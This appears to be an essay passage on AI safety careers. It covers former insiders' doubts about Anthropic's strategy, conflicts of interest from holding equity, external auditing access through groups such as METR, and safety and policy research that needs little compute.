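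Several former insiders doubt that good intentions will survive the competition. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the belief that Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors becomes a reason to keep it ahead, and then a reason to compromise on safety. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, says the company once doubted whether to do capability research at all but came to see pushing progress forward as desirable. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) accepts that commercial success helps the company influence policy and that it has probably improved some competitors' practices. However, CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it would need to pause for safety research. If so, helping the company stay ahead would add little time for that research.

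Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning about catastrophe. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff who stayed publicly endorsed his warning. Coxon and these colleagues largely agree about the danger but disagree about where one person can do most to reduce it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that competitors will also compete on safety.

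Owning shares makes that judgment harder, because staff may lose wealth if the company puts safety before growth. Carlsmith decided to accept this conflict of interest for now but keep reconsidering it. 80,000 Hours warns that keeping a financial stake after leaving can also worry later employers, such as governments and independent evaluators. People who have never worked at a company can feel pressure too. Douglas thinks junior researchers hold back criticism of frontier companies, and has heard people worry about antagonizing Anthropic. This evidence is anecdotal, but a newcomer who hopes for a job or a mentor there has an obvious reason to be cautious.

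Some researchers seek access to AI companies without working for them. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move to METR, which now has staff working inside Anthropic. Benton thinks governments won't restrain AI development while outsiders can't see what is happening at the companies. Evaluators can work to give outsiders a better view, but only as long as the companies grant access, and few such positions exist.

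### Research that needs few chips

A shortage of chips matters much less for some research on frontier AI, which can be done without a frontier model. A laptop can solve the equations in Gan's economic model, and Epoch AI's estimates of companies' chip fleets needed documents more than computing power.

Theoretical researchers can study what would make a safety method reliable before anyone tests it at scale. This work takes little compute, but they may need someone else's chips to find out whether their assumptions fit real models. Policy researchers proposing a cap on research compute, for example, need help from people who understand how companies schedule jobs, how auditors check records and what a legislature can enforce. A background in law, accounting or government can be more useful for this than experience in training models.

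Auditing mostly requires access and trust. METR's small team at Anthropic relied on interviews and internal records, which rented compute could not have replaced. Someone auditing compute disclosures would spend much of their time deciding whether a company had labeled its projects correctly. Newcomers can learn these methods on public documents and open models, but they need an institution's backing before a company will show them its logs.

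Even these fields use some compute. MATS offers fellows in its non-technical streams up to $8,000 a month for it, twice the monthly rate it offered all fellows the previous summer. Policy researchers can use models to read thousands of documents, and theorists can use them to check proofs for errors. They can usually scale that work back when money runs short, whereas a researcher who needs to train a large model may have to give up the experiment.
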